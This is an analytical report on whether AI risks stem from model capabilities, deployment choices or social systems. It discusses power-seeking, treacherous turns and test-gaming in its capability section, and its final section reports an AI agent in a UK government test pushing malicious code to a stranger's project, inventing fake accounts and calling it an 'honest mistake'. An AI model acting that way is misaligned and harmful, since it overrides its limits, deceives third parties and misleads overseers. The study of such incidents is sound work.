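# Where the Main Risks from Advanced AI to Human Values Lie: Capabilities, Deployment, or Social and Cultural Systems

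## The three answers and how to test them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means large models that can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A developer trains such a model on huge amounts of text and other data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Companies build the model into products, which people, firms and governments use within existing laws, markets and customs.

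Many people who study or regulate advanced AI think it threatens human values, the things people consider worth having or doing, such as life, freedom, honesty, fairness and the ability to decide for themselves. They agree much less about where the threat comes from. Some think it comes from what the models can do, some from how companies release them and what users do with them, and some from the institutions and culture around both. The answer affects where to direct limited money and political effort, because testing a model before release, watching for abuse afterwards and giving a regulator more staff are different jobs, mostly done by different people.

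Part of the disagreement is over terms. "Threat to human values" and "main" each have several meanings, so two people can agree on every fact and still give opposite answers about the main threat.

### What a threat to human values can mean

Most often the phrase means that people lose something they value. They die, or they survive but lose their freedom or their say in how they are governed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three extreme losses: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. It notes that disempowered people could still survive in material comfort. An argument that AI could cause severe disruption therefore does not establish that it could cause extinction.

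The phrase can also mean that AI acts on values that do not belong to the people it affects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, describes systems that pursue outcomes in conflict with human values, whatever their developers intended. The usual term is misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. At a Stanford workshop summarised in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected that alignment research wrongly assumes a single set of human desires and needs. If she is right, a model can do exactly what its developer wants and still act on values that many of its users reject, a case this definition of misalignment does not cover.

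Finally, AI may threaten the values themselves, either by changing what people care about or by freezing it. Grey and Segerie call the freezing "value lock-in", in which today's moral and political views become permanent before people have had time to improve them. A lock-in in 1750, for example, would have preserved slavery. Change isn't harmful in itself, since people revise their values all the time through argument and experience. It becomes a threat when it bypasses their judgement or when they can no longer undo it.

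In practice, a case can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A model with strange goals that never leaves a sealed test computer acts on values nobody shares but harms nobody. An obedient model can help a government take away its citizens' freedom. People whose values have shifted may be quite content with the result, so they would report no loss if surveyed.

### Three layers and a rule for borderline cases

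A risk can lie in the model, its deployment, or the social and cultural systems around both. It helps to think of these as layers and use a fixed rule to tell them apart.

A property belongs to the model if it carries over when someone copies the weights to a computer in another country and runs them there. Both capability and propensity pass this test. Capability is what the model can do, even if only when someone elicits it, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to write a convincing forgery but almost never do so unprompted. Inferring one from the other causes a good deal of confusion.

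Deployment covers who gets the model, for which tasks, and with what access, defaults, safeguards and supervision. Social and cultural systems are the incentives, laws, organisations, norms and habits within which people build and use AI.

The rule gives some answers that are not obvious:

- Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This happens in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and it alters the weights, so the refusals belong to the model. A separate filter that blocks the same requests belongs to deployment.
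- Giving a model a web browser, or permission to run programs, is a deployment choice, even though the combined system can then do more than the bare model could.
- Publishing the weights is also a deployment choice. It is an unusual one, because it passes most later deployment choices to whoever downloads them.
- If a manager orders a clerk to check every AI recommendation, that is supervision, hence deployment. If the clerk approves everything because the whole office is overworked and always has been, that is a habit, and it would survive a switch to another product.

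The rule sorts faults by the layer they occur in, not by their cause, which often lies in another layer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give an example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. On this account, the fault was a disabled safeguard, its cause was career and market pressure, and better vision software would not have prevented the crash.

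### Who gives which answer

According to the **capability** answer, the danger lies in the models, because systems that plan better than people could pursue goals that conflict with human interests and gain enough control to stop people from correcting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have argued versions of this, as have those who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) to lead to human extinction.

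**Deployment.** The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so safety depends on who uses it, for what, and under which checks. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues for this view, mainly about misuse, with a few exceptions such as sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

**Social and cultural systems.** Incentives, laws and habits determine which models companies build and how people use them. People could lose their influence step by step (gradual disempowerment) even if every AI follows its instructions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave an early version of this answer. More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of AI catastrophe should rest on identifiable social mechanisms.

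The name of the capability answer is slightly misleading, because the argument in its usual form requires both high capability and a bad propensity. A model that can do terrible things but has no tendency to do them is dangerous only if a person directs it or makes a mistake with it, and then deployment is already part of the explanation. It makes sense to treat capability and propensity as one answer because both are properties of the model, but evidence of capability is much easier to get than evidence of propensity.

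Few people hold any of these positions without qualification. Narayanan and Kapoor write that testing and aligning models is not useless. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to them, agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model and objects only to ruling out any level in advance.

### Two earlier ways of dividing the problem

The three answers have a history in earlier classifications of AI risk. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts usually divided these risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person does something unethical with it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories drew attention to "the last step in a causal chain". They added a third, structure: how technology shapes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment shapes technology. Their historical example is the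 European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which contributed to the war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Their categories suggest different remedies: changing a malicious person's motives or access for misuse, and more careful engineering for accidents. On the structural view, changing one agent's behaviour would, in many situations, leave the risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

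Four years later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked a different question, which was where evaluators should look. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes three layers of evaluation. For false information, an evaluator at the capability layer tests how often a system produces factual errors. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator tests whether people believe the errors, which depends on who they are and how clearly the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator examines whether trust in shared media suffers, which depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how people disagree when they label data, restates the scheme in full.

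Neither scheme matches the boundary rule exactly. In the older scheme, misuse involves a model able to help, a deployment that gives the user access, and perhaps a law that fails to deter. Weidinger and colleagues place filters in their capability layer because filters are technical components, but the boundary rule places them in deployment. They also say the boundaries between their layers are gradual.

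Their survey of existing tests matters more here than their classification. They collected the safety evaluations known to them up to October 2023 and found that most tested the capability layer and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, similarly criticises government testing bodies for relying mainly on standard industry benchmarks in their joint pre-release evaluations of two leading models. Researchers who mostly test models will mostly find problems in models, so the amount of evidence about a layer is a poor guide to the amount of risk in it.

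### Three meanings of "main"

Calling a layer the main source of risk may mean that it accounts for the largest share of expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of loss or more, or comparable damage to a civilisation's institutions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, twice as many as a practice that is certain to kill 500 people. Incident reports would include only the 500. So people who count incidents and people who weigh catastrophes can rank the layers differently without either making an error.

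Or "main" may mean the cause behind the other causes. The avalanche comparison and the Uber case both suggest this reading. But causes can form a loop, and then none of them comes first. Competition pushes companies to build more capable models, which in turn raise the stakes of competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe influence running in both directions.

For a policymaker, the most important meaning of where the main risks lie is where intervention does the most good. That place may not be the furthest upstream, even though a measure there would affect everything downstream. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the AI industry through seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and warns that interventions become blunter the further upstream they go. Restricting a model capability that helps attackers, for example, may also take away something useful to everyone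 else. One of the paper's design factors, drawn from the law of accidents, is to give responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party may be near either end of the chain.

A risk can also arise in one layer and be best treated in another. Kapoor and Narayanan see the danger of misuse in how people apply models, but their remedy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) is largely social, with defences spread across hospitals, power grids and other institutions.

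### The counterfactual test

We can make these disputes more precise by asking how the harm would change if one layer were different and the other two stayed the same. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define societal adaptation as lowering the expected damage from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, so the model and its spread stay the same and only the society differs.

Some invented numbers show what the test can do. Suppose a harm occurs only when three things come together. A developer builds a model capable of it (probability 0.5). Someone deploys that model in a risky way (0.4, given that the model exists). Institutions then fail to stop the result (0.2, given both of the others). The risk is

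0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Halving the capability term gives 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02, and halving the deployment or institutional term gives the same result. Reducing any of the three to zero removes the risk. If each layer were credited with all the harm that removing it would prevent, the credits would add up to 300 per cent. No layer has a larger share of the harm, because the harm cannot be divided among them.

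The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the point with bricklayers in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two men lay bricks side by side to build a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But when one man makes the mortar and his partner does the laying, nobody can sensibly work out each man's share by comparing the volume of mortar with that of the bricks.

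Suppose instead that harm can arrive by three separate routes, each sufficient on its own, with a probability of 0.01 through the model, 0.03 through deployment and 0.02 through social systems. Because these probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum, 0.06. Each route adds its own share of the risk, so the layers can be ranked, with deployment first.

| Layer whose risk is halved | Harm needs all three (starts at 0.04) | Separate routes (start at 0.06) |
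|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.02 | 0.055 |
| Deployment | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| Social and cultural systems | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Real harms probably mix the two patterns. If harm can arise through the joint route (0.04) or through deployment alone (0.03), the total risk is about 0.07. Halving the deployment risk lowers the total to 0.035, while halving either of the others lowers it only to 0.05. Reducing deployment risk helps most in this case because deployment is part of both routes.

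Even where all three factors are necessary, a policymaker can still have a reason to choose among them, because some cost less to address than others. If halving the chance of institutional failure is ten times cheaper than halving the chance that anyone builds the model, the policymaker should spend on institutions, although neither layer is "more responsible" for the harm. The Knight Institute essay argues that Hurricane Katrina, the failed levee, hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure together caused nearly 1,400 deaths, and it criticises the focus on the levee that led to a 14.5-billion-dollar flood control system. The essay seems right about the joint causation, but whether the levee was the wrong place to spend the money depends on how many deaths the same sum would have prevented elsewhere.

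Engineers have long done this kind of arithmetic. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety that made large-scale use of fault trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, as in the multiplication above, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. An event tree works forwards from a first failure through each safeguard that might or might not hold. Bayesian networks let the chance of a later step depend on what happened earlier. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the classical methods carry over to AI without a good deal of adaptation, since those methods assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They also report no consensus on the best current method. For most AI risks,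 then, nobody has trustworthy numbers to use, and the test has to rely on rougher judgements about whether the harm would have happened anyway, been much smaller, or not happened at all.

The formula still helps show what the camps disagree about. People who favor the capability answer typically think that once a sufficiently powerful and misaligned model exists, somebody will deploy it and no institution will be able to stop it. On this view, the second and third terms are close to 1 and will stay there, so only the model is left to work on. People who favor the deployment answer think that capable models will spread whatever anyone does, so the first term is close to 1 and the useful work is on the later terms. The camps disagree about which terms can change, and evidence can bear on that. It is also unclear whether one formula fits every risk. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against always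 multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors because human misuse, for example, can do severe damage through systems with very little autonomy.

Because the test holds two layers fixed while changing the third, it misses any influence that one layer has through another. Suppose the 0.4 for risky deployment comes from ten competing firms, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing the model carelessly. If one firm becomes perfectly careful, the figure falls only from 0.40 to 0.37, which illustrates the structural view's objection about single agents. A law that halves the chance at every firm lowers the figure to about 0.22. The law belongs to the social layer but acts entirely through deployment, so a strict application of the test would attribute none of the reduction to the social layer. The remedy is to ask, for each case, both what changes if one layer changes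 alone and what changes if the other layers are free to respond.

### When everyone uses the same model

Lewontin also warns against a mistake that is easy to make with real data. Nobody can say how much of one man's height comes from his genes and how much from his upbringing, so researchers instead measure how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes and how much with variation in environment. The result depends on how much each factor varies in the population under study. If everyone has the same version of a gene, that gene explains none of the variation, however strongly it affects height.

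The same thing happens with AI. Suppose a hundred hospitals all use one model. The model contributes a factor of 0.5 to the risk of a harmful error, and deployment contributes a factor ranging from 0.2 at the most careful hospital to 0.6 at the least careful, so the risks range from 0.1 to 0.3. A researcher who compares the hospitals will correctly find that deployment explains all of the difference between them. She would be wrong to conclude that the model does not matter, because a model with a factor of 0.05 would cut the risk tenfold at every hospital. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake in a laboratory. If she runs twenty models through one test with the same instructions and tools, she has held deployment fixed and can find differences only between models.

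A factor that explains a large share of the variation also isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. Lewontin pointed out that even when a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning all of its variation is due to genes, a simple change in the environment can alter it completely. He was arguing against the belief that a highly heritable trait must resist environmental change. Similarly, every difference in harm between AI users might be due to which model they had, yet a single new safeguard, the same for everyone, might remove most of the harm.

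Later philosophers of biology have mostly taken the criticism further. Robert Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), accepts that one factor may be responsible for more variation than another across a population, but argues that the standard statistical technique is badly suited to measuring even that. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's own examples blur effects with measurable factors, and so hide how hard it is to get from an observed difference to a measurable cause. This is a reason for more caution about shares, since labeling a column of data "deployment" does not identify what the careful hospitals did differently.

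Lewontin wanted to replace shares with the "norm of reaction", a table showing the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for AI would show the harm from each of several models under each of several deployments, ideally in more than one kind of institution. A study that fills in only one row or column can show that a layer matters, but not that it matters more than the layers the study held fixed.

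## The argument that capability itself is the main danger

The argument that capability itself is the main danger is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is blunter, and its title nearly states its whole conclusion. Bostrom is less certain of the outcome, but the two books share four claims: AI systems will surpass people at strategy and technology; nobody knows how to ensure that these systems have the intended goals; resources and freedom from correction are useful for almost any goal; and the first serious failure may be irreversible.

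### From better planning to loss of control

Machines have room to surpass people because the human brain works under tight physical limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, repeats a comparison of Bostrom's: a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer can run about two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Speed alone doesn't make a good strategist, so supporters usually add an analogy with other species. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because of human intelligence, not strength. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, and intelligence is not the same as power. People can also steer much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

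Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. This is only a claim about what is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect trouble, based on how models are trained. Developers do not write goals into a model but adjust its weights until its outputs score well, and many different internal goals could produce the same good scores. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so produced people with a taste for sweetness, who then invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

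The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because developers constantly test their systems and revise the design, which evolution never did. It is less clear whether their tests measure the right thing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

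The claim about resources, which Bostrom calls "instrumental convergence", applies even to systems without malice. Whether a system's goal is to cure a disease, win a lawsuit or count grains of sand, it will get further with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off or changes its goal. The claim is stronger for a system that pursues large goals over years than for one that finishes a small task and stops, which has very little to gain from power. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise caution that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Present models sometimes overstep their limits while pursuing an assigned task, as in the UK government test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but this falls short of seeking control over people.

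Such a failure might be irreversible because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not *trying* to spread. If the system understood its situation, it might also behave well until resistance no longer mattered, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests would then be expected from both a safe system and a dangerous one that was waiting to act. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers, who normally learn from failures, would have to succeed on the first attempt where failure would be irreversible.

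Much of this argument depends on how fast capabilities grow. If they grow gradually, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people can survive and study. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap, or on one system coming to dominate the world, because many separate failures could add up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument that AI would cause extinction also has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, since people live in scattered places and very different circumstances.

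### Carlsmith's estimate

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Everything they describe had to happen by 2070. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and the plans reflect a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power over people would achieve.

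Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The layer assignments follow the boundary rule used for all the cases here and are not Carlsmith's.

| Premise, shortened | Probability | Running product | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.65 | Model (capability) |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 | Social |
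| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 | Model (propensity), partly deployment |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact (roughly, over a trillion dollars of damage) | 0.65 | 0.14 | Model (propensity) and deployment |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.05 | Model (capability) and social |
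| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 | None: a judgement of value |

The product is 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

Only the first premise is about capability alone. The incentives belong to the social layer, since they consist of what companies and governments stand to gain. Whether a flawed system looks attractive enough to release depends on its behaviour and on how carefully the people releasing it examine it. Whether local failures grow into a general loss of power depends on how strong the systems are and how well everyone else responds, which is why Carlsmith's chapter on correction discusses early warnings and competition for power. The leading capability argument therefore depends on all three layers. Halving the chance of strong incentives from 0.80 to 0.40, perhaps by treaty, would lower the estimate to about 2.6 per cent, the same result as halving the chance that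 the systems are feasible.

In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his total to more than 10 per cent. The abstract gives no new figures for the separate premises. If he had become certain only that such systems would be feasible, the total would have risen to 7.9 per cent. If he had also become certain about the incentives, it would have reached 9.9 per cent. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps: how hard it is to get propensities right, how likely power-seeking is, how likely it is to go uncorrected, or how bad the result would be.

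Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so it takes Carlsmith's first two premises as given. Given those premises, Carlsmith's original numbers put the chance of catastrophe at 9.9 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to 100, though for systems that may well be stronger than the ones Carlsmith defines. People who all expect very capable AI can therefore differ by a factor of ten on the chance of catastrophe, and nearly all of that difference comes from their estimates of propensity and correction.

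These numbers are all estimates, and Carlsmith described his own as subjective and highly unstable. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is, if the forecaster forgets that each step assumes the earlier ones. The total covers only one route to catastrophe. How to divide the argument is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list, which includes the claim that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. That claim is worth listing separately because a model that can tell a test from real work can behave differently in each.

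### Why the risk from July 2026 models was low

The argument can be partly compared with assessments of existing models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal system called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report addresses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

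Anthropic concludes that the risk from misalignment is low. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes would probably limit much of the harm from any misalignment that does exist. In February the company had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

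METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples they read in the unredacted version, which were missing from the public one, made them think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

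This supports the view that capability itself is the main danger. Of the protections Anthropic described, METR relied most on the models not being good enough at the relevant tasks, and developers are working hard to remove that limit. If the next model is much more capable and nothing else improves, METR will lose its main reason for agreeing.

The review supports the view that capability is necessary for catastrophe, since weak models are unlikely to cause one whatever their propensities, but it does not show that capability is enough. METR's doubts about alignment training were also doubts about the evidence, and a model may be well aligned even though nobody can demonstrate it. This part of the assessment does not cover people who misuse an obedient model, or the slow effects of AI on institutions. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's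 own report, and gave the company a right of veto, although Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

It is hard to measure how much protection limited capability still offers. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research problem, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

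By November the margin of safety looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, this time with much fuller access to unpublished data from Anthropic. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters to the superintelligence argument because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time safeguards have to catch up.

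### What novices could do in a laboratory

Capability could also be dangerous because people could misuse it, and biology is the usual example. Models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that ability helps novices do laboratory work.

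Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, the internet and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both also received four hours of general training, after which one group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

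Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have helped a little on single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered success) to 2.62.

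A model can score highly on a biology test and still give a beginner little practical help. Part of the reason is that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Whether a model's capability leads to harm therefore also depends on the user's skill, which can remain limited even as the model's test scores improve.

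But part of the gap between test and laboratory results was due to the models' lack of capability. On the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. A better model could correct these errors without any change in the user, so that part of the gap may not be a lasting barrier.

The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

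The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants used systems now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised models and better tools were already appearing. The participants were beginners, so the trial cannot show how much AI helps a trained biologist who can spot its mistakes. On the other hand, the laboratory was already equipped and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could do the whole job alone.

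Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given a less reassuring account. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he attributed the company's strong biological safeguards to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to possible attempts at misuse that it had blocked. He did not give the size of the effect in that reply, so it cannot be compared numerically with the trial. His statement is still a reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026.

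Those safeguards were not always running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off for about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Safety in those conversations depended on what the models could do or would refuse to do, and on the contractors not wanting to build a weapon. If beginners gained as little from models of that period as the trial suggests, the missing filters mattered less than they would with a more capable model.

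### Can the other layers compensate?

Critics can accept nearly all of this argument and still object that capability alone is never enough to cause harm. Somebody has to connect the model to something, and somebody else has to fail to stop what follows. Several of Carlsmith's own premises support this objection, because they concern deployment, incentives and correction.

The best reply is that the terms are not independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a model is dangerous, deployment fails with probability 0.4 and institutions then fail with probability 0.2, so harm follows in 8 per cent of cases. If the model can find the gaps in its monitoring, persuade its supervisors and recognise when it is being tested, both probabilities might rise to 0.9. Harm would then follow in 81 per cent of cases, even though nobody had become more careless. On this view, beyond some level of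 capability, the other layers no longer offer much protection.

The reply is coherent, and it explains why people who accept that harm has many causes may still call capability the main one. But two of its assumptions are open to dispute. One is that the model is working against its supervisors. A very capable model with no propensity to do so doesn't cause them this problem, and may even help them watch other models. Better evidence about propensity could therefore change the estimate as much as a limit on capability would.

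The other assumption is that control improves more slowly than capability. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. If the first quantity grows faster than the second, the gap widens. But neither has an agreed scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki are careful about what follows. Safeguards may remain adequate while the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. They add that quite limited systems can be hard to control if they are numerous enough or connected to important decisions. So there may be no single level of capability at which the other layers stop working, and nobody has yet shown where such a level would be.

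*AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. A year earlier, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. These judgements are consistent if the danger grows with capability and the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence of how future ones will behave. The estimate is the opinion of one well-placed person, who knows the training methods at first hand but has no past superintelligences to check his forecast against.

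Others who share the worry put more of the blame on the conditions AI companies work under. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, fears AI agents with "capabilities we can't effectively constrain", but he also writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. A company that fully accepts the capability argument can still keep building if it expects its rivals to. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and such an agreement would have to work through governments and law.

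## An AI agent that attacked real people during a UK government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using programs and the internet. During the test, the agent tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project. Although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, it invented several people to persuade the person who maintains the project to accept the code.

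The case is far smaller than the catastrophes that Bostrom or Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but it involved an existing model. Researchers also replayed it many times, changing either the information given to the model or the model itself, so it allows something close to a counterfactual test.

### The attack

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a routine test of hacking skill, known as capture the flag, in which each agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 runs on two such networks. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

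XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the order of events in that run. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press for approval. After an outside developer warned that the change was dangerous, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again.

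The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff had noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Causes in all three layers

Only one of the causes AISI named belongs to the model, and that is Mythos 5's propensity to pursue its goal persistently. When the obvious routes failed, the model tried others, some of which involved deceiving people.

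Most of the other causes lay in how the agents were deployed. The testers had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. They had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was watching the runs live.

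The instructions for some of the tasks also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, though a nearly impossible task may well push an agent towards rule-breaking.

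The last cause is organisational. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. AISI describes these settings as common practice in tests of leading models. The open connection was therefore a fault in deployment that arose partly from the norms of AI testing.

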